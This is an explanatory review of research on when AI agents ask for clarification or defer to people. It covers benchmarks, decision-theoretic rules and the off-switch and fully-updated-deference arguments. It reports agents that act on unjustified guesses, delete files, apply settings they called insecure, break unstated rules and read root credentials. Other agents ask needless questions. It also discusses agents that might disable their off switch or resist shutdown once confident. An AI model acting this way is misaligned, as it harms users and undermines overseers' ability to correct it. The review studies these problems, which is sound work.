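On ALFWorld, separate scores improved F1 by 73% over the first method and 36% over the second. But an agent that always asks (last row) already gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the tasks are incomplete, since its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. With separate scores, the agent made the right decision about asking on 68% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On WebShop it was right on only 49%.

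The models also varied a lot. GLM-4.7 scored an F1 of 0.76 on WebShop, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 and asked for clarification on only about a tenth of the incomplete requests.

Part of the improvement may come from firmer wording. All three prompts told the agent to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Matsnev's prompt also told it to be meticulous about any open parameter and required it to ask above the threshold. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of these instructions from that of having two scores.

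### No threshold suits every model

Matsnev repeated the test with thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Mean F1 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.50 on ALFWorld, and 0.46, 0.46 and 0.29 on WebShop. A threshold of 0.25 or 0.5 therefore looks reasonable on average, but individual models responded in opposite ways, so the same request uncertainty score evidently means different things for different models. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked on less than 4% of the incomplete ALFWorld tasks, while DeepSeek had its best result, an F1 of 0.88.

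A score may not mean the same thing even when the same model reports it twice. If the scores stayed fixed, raising the threshold could not increase the number of requests for clarification. Yet GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 64% of incomplete WebShop tasks with a threshold of 0.25 and on 83% with a threshold of 0.5. The threshold is part of the prompt, so changing it may change the scores the model reports.

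The extra reporting also seems to distract the agent. Across all models and five benchmarks, average task success was 28.6% with the simplest method, 27.8% with scores kept in history and 27.0% with separate scores. Each combination ran only once on 100 tasks, so differences this small could be noise. GPT-5.1's drop on a set of simulated websites was larger, from 32.1% to 19.2%. In runs that only the simplest method completed, Matsnev found agents that argued at length about whether the goal was complete and then gave little thought to the action. With all three methods, agents' stated confidence in their actions exceeded their success rates.

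Deleting words from an instruction is an artificial way to make it ambiguous, as Matsnev acknowledges. The benchmarks also don't test whether the agent can ask a good question, because it can get the complete instruction with a single generic request for clarification.

### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench requires agents to ask specific questions. Annotators took 150 software tasks and 150 database queries from existing benchmarks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. They stored the missing answers in a registry that the agent cannot read. Resolving one gap never reveals the answer to another, and the annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill by guessing, such as a default of three retries. Reference models were allowed to pass at most 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given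 all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) behind the tool compares each question with the registry. If the question targets a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. The matching has 97% precision and 91% recall against human labels.

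Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with Ask-F1. Precision is the share of its questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 4/50 = 8% and its recall is 4/5 = 80%, so

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%

An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

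The researchers ran four models, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
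| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates drop sharply partly because the agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 found each of four gaps independently with a probability of 0.61, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% of database tasks it passed. Finding about three fifths of the gaps is a much better performance than the pass rates suggest, though it may not be good enough for a user who needs a correct query.

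To check whether the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the database task descriptions and the ask_human tool, with no way to inspect the database, run queries or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%, and fell least on contradictions, which are often visible in the instruction itself. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of these gaps.

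The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and tended to proceed on a false belief. In one run, GPT-5.4 needed data on "stable economic conditions" and used a column whose own documentation described it as absent from the database. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them poorly targeted. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, even when it could have asked a question. Among its database failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong objective, this happened in 9 of 20 when the model couldn't ask and 8 of 20 when it could.

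Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps that annotators chose so that guessing would fail. An agent could therefore do well by always assuming that something is missing, as long as it asked the right questions. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that agent would ask unnecessary questions when the instructions were complete. Matsnev's tasks can measure this because half of them have complete instructions.

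### Newer models and a training experiment

Newer models do much better. In a later table by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 53%, the highest of the ten models on both measures. On the software tasks it passed 32%, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a more recent leaderboard from Scale Labs, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, MuseSpark 1.3 scores 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. All three are well above GPT-5.5, whether these scores are pass rates or Ask-F1. The original finding that no frontier model asks well is out of date, at least for gaps of this kind.

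Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning on 120 tasks and tested on 30 others, separately for database and software work. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

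According to Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and pass rates rose as well. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks. This suggests it learned something more general than which database details tend to be missing.

However, the reward encourages the agent to ask even when a question will probably be wasted. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap exceeds about 15%. All the training tasks contained gaps, so the agent couldn't learn that some instructions need no questions. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, but it may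 partly have learned that something is always missing in these tasks.

### Differences between models

Trinh and colleagues attribute poor help-seeking to the models, because each model family failed in a similar way on both kinds of task. But all their agents ran in the same harness, the program that assembles a model's context, passes on its tool calls and keeps it running. The experiment therefore couldn't show how much the harness mattered. Two other benchmarks help separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

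*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete variants. It classifies each variant by running agents on it. A variant is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed and the end states vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably work out what is missing. Because the classes depend on what the agents did, a variant classified as outcome-critical might be benign for a stronger agent.

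The researchers then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who would answer only about the missing information. The share of runs in which a model asked at least one question varied widely:

| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
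| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

How often an agent asks depends on the model, and GPT-5.2 asked the most in every column. But the extra questions didn't always improve results. On the tool-use tasks, asking raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points each, although GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in most of the tool-use and office runs but rarely during code repair. Both the tasks and the harness changed between columns, so either could explain the difference. Another test kept both fixed and changed only a note in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, but 124 when told that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It met an average of 25.6 percentage points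 more of each task's checkpoints in the first case, and 16.7 more in the second, than in runs where it couldn't ask. A developer can halve the number of questions by changing a few words in the prompt, but loses some of the benefit of asking.

### Differences between harnesses

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested every combination of five models and four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw) on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, which left the goal, the context (details such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. They ran each combination three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

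Huang and colleagues report that how often agents ask for clarification varies more by harness than by model. The standard deviation of the asking rate was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. This difference depends almost entirely on NullClaw, under which agents asked in an average of 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three harnesses.

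The effect of a harness also depends on the model. Replacing OpenClaw with NullClaw raised the average rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed tasks without breaking a constraint by 8.6 points, but lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1 points. Developers therefore need to test the combination they intend to use.

The type of gap mattered even more for asking:

| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Asked for clarification |
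|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents noticed a missing goal most often, probably because it stops them from working. A missing constraint doesn't stop them. They finished these tasks as often as fully specified ones, but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs and asked in only 5%.

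The 95% figure overstates how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the researchers added tools that gave access to restricted material and judged the agents by rules that had been removed from the instruction. Still, some of the restricted material was plainly sensitive. In one task, to create a storage bucket, agents read an account profile and a packet of root credentials.

Agents asked more questions when goals and context were missing than when they were ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a detail with vague wording such as "the file". The vague wording, which can make an instruction sound complete, often led agents to make confident mistakes, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to see.

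Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions. They estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints. These estimates generously assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent hasn't already done any damage, but even then answers can't help much when the agent so rarely asks questions.

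### Computer-use agents that guess

Computer-use agents operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard, so a wrong guess can change files and settings immediately. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks designed to elicit "blind goal-directedness", which they define as pursuing a goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. A third of the tasks were ambiguous or incomplete. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a directory, but the directory contains two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its file name without reading either one, and deleted all the files. In another, an agent assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability to reduce their tax bill.

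On the ambiguous tasks, the agents showed an intention to act on an unjustified assumption in 74.0% of cases and carried it out in 42.6%. The rate of intention on these tasks ranged from 56.7% for Claude Opus 4 to 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Across all 90 tasks, it averaged 80.8%. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in everyday use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

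Asking the agent to pause and reflect before each step helped, reducing the overall rate from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. But some agents recognised a problem and still went ahead. One was told to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. It wrote that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure setting. Like Claude's submissions in HiL-Bench, this is a failure to act on a doubt the agent had already stated. A better detector of ambiguity wouldn't fix it, but a rule outside the model that blocks the action might.

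### Stating an assumption and carrying on

A reasonable objection is that questions are a nuisance. A good assistant often picks the most likely reading, says which one it picked, and continues with the work. The user can correct it afterwards, and usually won't need to.

Of the 100 code-repair variants in LHAW, 35 were benign, so asking about them would mostly have wasted the user's time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the code-repair variants without a way to ask questions, and its pass rate stayed the same when it was given a tool for asking. But it asked in only 11% of the runs with the tool, so the result is weak evidence of what more questions would have achieved. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs with the tool, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%.

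Wen and colleagues studied agents that state their assumptions. They removed or obscured up to three kinds of detail in research questions and scored the resulting reports against the original, complete questions. When they did this to all three kinds, where present, the agent DR Tulu's average score on one benchmark fell from 0.79 to 0.29. The reports remained well supported by their sources but answered a different question. When they removed the mention of tonsillectomy from a question about treating bleeding with nebulised tranexamic acid, the answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score halved. In another case, leaving out the severity of a skin disease did no harm, because the report covered severe cases anyway.

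Most of the time the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap.

This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice a gap mainly when the question has become very unclear, and those questions would produce worse reports whatever the agent did. A fair test would have the agent answer the same question twice, once with an assumption and once after asking. The study also had no user to read the assumption and correct it, which is the main reason to state one. DR Tulu can't hold a multi-turn conversation, so unsurprisingly it almost never asked.

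The objection is strongest when the guess is probably right and a wrong guess is easy to repair. A user who receives a report on the wrong patients loses some time but can run the search again. If the storage agent deletes a folder and then explains that it took "old" to mean over a year, the explanation comes too late to help. Stating the assumption first and waiting for a reply would amount to asking a question. Assumptions about permission are especially hard to handle this way, because an agent can't undo having read a file of root credentials. In AM-Bench, agents asked least about missing rules.

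## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

An agent that notices an ambiguity still has to decide whether to ask about it. Asking takes someone's time, and the answer may be wrong or may not change what the agent does. Decision theory has rules for weighing these considerations, and most of the rules require an estimate of how well the person will decide.

### From abstaining to deferring

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, covers abstention at a fixed cost. A classifier loses 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and λ for declining to answer. As Lin and colleagues restate the rule, the classifier should decline when

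max_y P(y | x) < 1 − λ

If the most likely label has probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p for answering and λ for declining. With λ = 0.1, the classifier answers only when p is at least 0.9.

Under Chow's rule, the cases to leave out are always the most uncertain ones. This changes when a person takes over the decision, because people find some cases easy and others as hard as the agent does. Learning to defer therefore includes the person's mistakes in the objective:

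minimise E[(1 − r(x)) ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)]

Here f(x) is the agent's choice, m(x) is the person's, and c is the penalty for asking. The function r(x) is 1 if the agent defers and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy is to defer in each case where the agent's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus c. Some obvious loss functions for training an agent to defer don't produce this policy.

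Suppose every mistake costs 1 and asking costs 0.05:

| File | Agent's expected loss | Owner's expected loss | Owner's loss plus cost of asking | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report by a former colleague | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | Agent |
| Spreadsheet the owner edits daily | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Owner |
| Temporary file | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Agent |

The agent is least sure about the former colleague's report, but the owner hardly knows more about it than the agent does. Asking about it would reduce the expected loss by 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking. Asking about the spreadsheet is a much better use of the owner's time, although the agent is fairly confident about it.

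### What an answer is worth

Deleting the old file in daily use earns +1 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, or −5.3 on average. Leaving the file earns 0, so it is the best action without help.

If the owner always answers correctly, the agent deletes the file 70% of the time, for a reward of 1, and leaves it the other 30%, for a reward of 0. The answer is worth 0.7, so asking a question with a penalty of 0.5 gives a net gain of 0.2.

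Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever objective is right. The expected reward from following the answer is

0.7 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 × (−20) = 0.665 − 0.3 = 0.365

This is less than 0.5, so the agent should leave the file without asking. Most of the drop comes from the 1.5% of cases in which the owner wrongly approves the deletion. The question stops being worth 0.5 once the error rate passes about 3%.

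The general quantity is the value of information:

value of information = E_a[max_x E[U(x) | a]] − max_x E[U(x)]

Here U(x) is the reward from action x, and a is the answer. The formula compares the highest reward the agent can expect after hearing the answer with the highest it can expect now. The agent should ask if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

The value of information can't be negative, because an agent can disregard an answer it doesn't trust. If the owner erred more than about 10% of the time, the agent would do better to leave the file even after hearing "delete", so the answer would have no value. An agent that defers can't disregard the answer, because the owner's choice takes effect. With a 15% error rate, deferring has an expected reward of 0.595 − 0.9 = −0.305, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

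Clarification can also settle more than one decision. If two old files are in daily use and the same objective applies to both, one answer from the owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 0.73, so the question is worth asking after all. However, a wrong answer now leads the agent to delete both files.

### Learning about the objective

A different way to choose questions is to ask whatever reveals most about the objective. If θ is the objective and H is entropy, then

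information gain = H(θ) − E_a[H(θ | a)]

In the storage example, a perfect answer removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the objective. If the owner answers wrongly 5% of the time, the information gained falls by 30%, to 0.62 bits, but the value of the answer falls by 48%, because entropy does not measure the harm from a wrong deletion.

The two measures can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent also doesn't know which of two equally likely folder names the owner prefers, and a wrong guess carries a penalty of 0.1. Asking about the name would yield one bit of information but be worth only 0.05. If the agent is considering an old, *unused* file, asking about the objective still yields 0.88 bits but is worth nothing for that file, since both objectives favour deleting it. Information gain makes more sense when the agent will face many later decisions and can't yet tell which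 ones the answer will affect.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a language model to ask questions on this basis. They used τ-bench (tau-bench), where an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. A separate small model, the clarifier, looks at the result of each tool call and either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward in training is

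R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the customer's true goal, written out in L tokens, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting exchange can earn a negative reward. In training, the simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific questions, because generic questions would have earned reward if the customer had been more forthcoming.

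The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the average results for the two domains were:

| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
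| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but with complete instructions from the start | 18.0% | 0 |

Across five agent models, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success was 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where a single task changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Clarification also had limited room to help, since the Qwen3-8B agent failed 82% of tasks even with complete instructions.

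When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further. They suggest that too many exchanges distract the agent. Their reward doesn't include the customer's time or the consequences of a mistake. The reward probably worked because most details of a τ-bench goal affect what the agent has to do. Computing it also requires the true goal, which is available in a benchmark but not for a real customer.

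### How much help can still achieve

Over a longer task, the value of help depends on when it arrives. An agent that is about to delete the wrong folder and one that has just deleted it are both likely to fail, but a person can only rescue the task in the first case. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage:

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

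Here h is the history so far, Q_i(h) is the expected reward after intervention i, minus the cost of intervening, and Q_continue(h) is the expected reward if the agent carries on alone. The probability of failure depends only on what happens if the agent carries on alone, so it can be equally high for a task that help would save and for one that would fail even with help.

Normally we can observe only the outcome of the option the agent chose. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded tasks to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting from there. They used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with two small language models as agents and an ideal expert. They assigned quitting a value of zero. They then trained controllers to choose an option based only on the task history, and measured regret, the average shortfall from the best of the three outcomes.

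They kept the input features, learning algorithm and decision rule the same and changed only what the controller learned to predict:

| What the controller predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail alone | 0.513 |
| Reward if the agent continues | 0.451 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention will succeed | 0.124 |
| Reward after the intervention | 0.094 |
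| Reward after continuing and after the intervention, separately | 0.069 |

Predicting the two rewards separately works best partly because quitting is right only when neither option is worth more than zero, and the difference between the rewards doesn't show whether that is the case. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the risk score wouldn't separate these cases, because it changes the scores but not their order. In another set of tests, mostly in the middle of tasks, handing over only when failure was predicted did slightly worse (regret 0.286) than handing over every time (0.263).

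In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the time and succeeded on 45% of tasks. A controller that responded to predicted failure handed over 48% of the time and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was only the same model checking its own answer. No person took part, and the training needs an environment that researchers can replay to compare results, which isn't possible in a real office for actions such as deleting a folder.

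Help can also spoil a task that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that predicts whether an agent will fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When failure looks likely, the small model interrupts by either undoing the agent's last action or adding a warning. On a set of multi-step questions, these interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% or less.

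If the agent fails a share p of tasks alone, and interrupting rescues a share r of the failures but ruins a share d of the successes, then

change in success rate = p r − (1 − p) d

Interrupting therefore helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so interrupting would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of tasks. It failed 89%, and interruptions did help a little. A warning gives the agent much less information than an informed person's answer would, so r and d may be different for deferral. The formula still applies, with r as the share of the agent's mistakes that the person corrects and d as the share of its good decisions that the person spoils.

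### The off-switch game

So far the designer has wanted the agent to ask, and has only had to decide when it should. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that maximises expected reward has any incentive to let a person decide. In the game, a robot can take an action immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, but the robot is uncertain about U. If the robot waits, the person either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

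Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

This repeats the storage calculation. If U is 1 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, the expected gain from asking, Δ, is 0.7 when the owner never errs and 0.365 when the owner errs 5% of the time. The game includes no penalty for asking.

A perfectly rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure its action is good. But if the robot is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the storage agent is certain that a deletion is worth +1, and its owner wrongly blocks 5% of such deletions. Waiting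 then earns 0.95 on average, so the agent prefers to delete without asking.

The incentive also disappears if the robot regards the person's decision as unrelated to U. Sometimes the robot shouldn't have this incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds the example of trading shares in milliseconds, where a person may know what they want but can't process the data in time.

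What kind of mistakes people make can matter more than how many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

With β = 1, the storage agent's owner would wrongly block 27% of the harmless deletions but almost never approve a harmful one. The owner's answer is then worth 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.51, which is just enough to justify asking and more than the answer would be worth from an owner who errs 5% of the time in both directions.

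In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person first communicates their preferences to a robot, which estimates them with a machine-learning model. The paper proves that, when the person has limited rationality, the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about those preferences. A model that produces a single best guess, with no measure of uncertainty, would therefore be a poor basis for an agent that is supposed to defer.

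### Fully updated deference

If uncertainty is what makes the agent defer, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online encyclopaedia article, develops this objection. Suppose an agent has narrowed the possible objectives to two, each equally likely, and that people know which is right:

| Option | Value under the true objective |
|---|---|
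| Pursue a compromise between the two objectives | 40 |
| Shut down and leave people to it | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which objective is right, then pursue it | 100 |

The numbers here are invented to show the structure of the argument. The off-switch game compares shutting down, worth 70, with acting on present beliefs, worth 40, so shutting down is better. An agent that can also learn by watching people has a third option, worth 100. According to *The Veto Variable*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. An agent that foresees this could resist shutdown from the start.

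The outcome is harmless if the true objective is one of the two. If it isn't, the agent becomes confident in whichever wrong candidate fits best, and then treats people's objections as mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the extreme example of an AI that is trying to serve people's preferences and plans to tile the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, unsure only about which colour that is. The article places the argument in a dispute between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which favours building agents uncertain about human preferences.

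Defenders of such agents reply that if the true objective is among the candidates and the agent reasons well, it refuses to shut down only when shutting down really would be worse for people. They say the danger comes from a missing candidate or badly calibrated beliefs, which would cause trouble for almost any design. This seems right, but it gives up much of what made the off-switch result attractive. People want an off switch largely in case the designers made a mistake, and the list of candidate objectives is one of the things designers are most likely to get wrong.

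Arbital argues that another possible fix, making the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people, would remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which objective is right, which would make their behaviour evidence about the objective. If the agent thought that no evidence could show which objective is right, it would average over the candidate objectives and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

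Agents may be so far from knowing everything people want that their uncertainty about human values as a whole will last as long as anyone needs it to. But on a narrow task with a short list of candidate objectives, a KWIK learner soon runs out of questions, even if the right objective was never on the list. The storage agent's designers could require the owner's approval for certain deletions however sure the agent is. Such a rule doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty, but it gives the agent no reason of its own to respect the rule.

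### The person's time and attention

The calculations above treat the burden of answering a question as fixed, but it depends on how many other questions the person gets. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies language agents in a small simulated workspace and finds that they asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests, for example about which draft the user meant when the context already made it clear. A person supervising many such agents would spend much of the day on needless questions. The overseer in this study was a rule-based program, so the study could count interventions but not measure how tired or annoyed a person would get. The agents in HiL-Bench and AM-Bench mostly asked too few questions, so one threshold for asking is unlikely to suit all agents.

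In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty participants, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. When the robot got stuck, they could place a waypoint to guide it. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had barely moved or explored nothing new for about ten seconds. In the third, it used a policy, learned from earlier missions, of asking when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work.

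| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked, because people then had to keep watching it. So an agent that asks fewer questions may not save its supervisor effort. The learned policy did better than the fixed rule on every measure in the table, which supports predicting how useful help will be. However, participants didn't trust the robot significantly more, and it needed help with navigation rather than with finding out what people wanted.

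When several questions are waiting, each new one delays the others. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this delay in the cost of deferring. Their system sends a question to an expert if

c_e (1 − h) > M(b)

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer, h is the language model's accuracy at its present level of confidence, and M(b) is the cost of adding a question to a queue of b others. M(b) covers the review itself and the extra waiting. If a wrong answer costs 10 and M(b) is 1, the system defers whenever the model is less than 90% accurate. If a backlog raises M(b) to 3, it defers only below 70%.

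For the storage agent, suppose the owner answers one question every two hours on average, and each hour of waiting subtracts 0.01 from the value of asking. A new question behind b others waits 2(b + 1) hours on average, which subtracts 0.02(b + 1). A perfect answer is worth 0.2 more than the basic penalty for asking, so the question is worth asking only if fewer than nine others are waiting. If more questions keep arriving, the limit is lower because the new question delays them too.

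The system that Saketos and colleagues study has to learn how accurate the language model is, and it gets feedback only on the questions it defers, after the expert has answered them. If early results make the model look too reliable, the system stops deferring and gets no feedback that could correct the error. To prevent this, their algorithm uses a low estimate of accuracy until it has more evidence. In simulations with a medical question set, taking the queue of deferred questions into account made no difference when experts could keep up and reduced costs when they couldn't. The simulations assume that experts always answer correctly, however long the queue is.

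A busy person may instead start approving requests without reading them. Suppose the storage agent's owner does this with probability q and otherwise answers perfectly. Handing over the decision is then worth 0.7(1 − q) − 5.3q, or 0.7 − 6q, which falls below a 0.5 penalty for asking once q exceeds about 3%. If the owner habitually clicked "keep" instead, the value would be 0.7(1 − q), which stays above 0.5 until q reaches almost 29%. A designer can therefore make inattention much less harmful by making the safe option the easiest to choose.

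Needless questions probably encourage owners to approve requests without reading them. If nine requests in ten need no thought, approving them all unread is a reasonable way to get through the day, and an attacker could exploit this habit by flooding the owner with requests. A pointless question can therefore lead to a worse answer to the next important one. Neither the robot study nor the queueing model measures this effect, so a designer would have to estimate q directly, for example by mixing in a few requests with known right answers.

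Some unreliable answers become useful once corrected. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth their price, but they become valuable once the bias is removed. Their algorithm learns such corrections while it decides which experts to pay, and on four test datasets it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. Early on, a half-learned correction can make a useful expert look worthless. To avoid giving up on such experts too soon, the algorithm favours those who might still prove useful.

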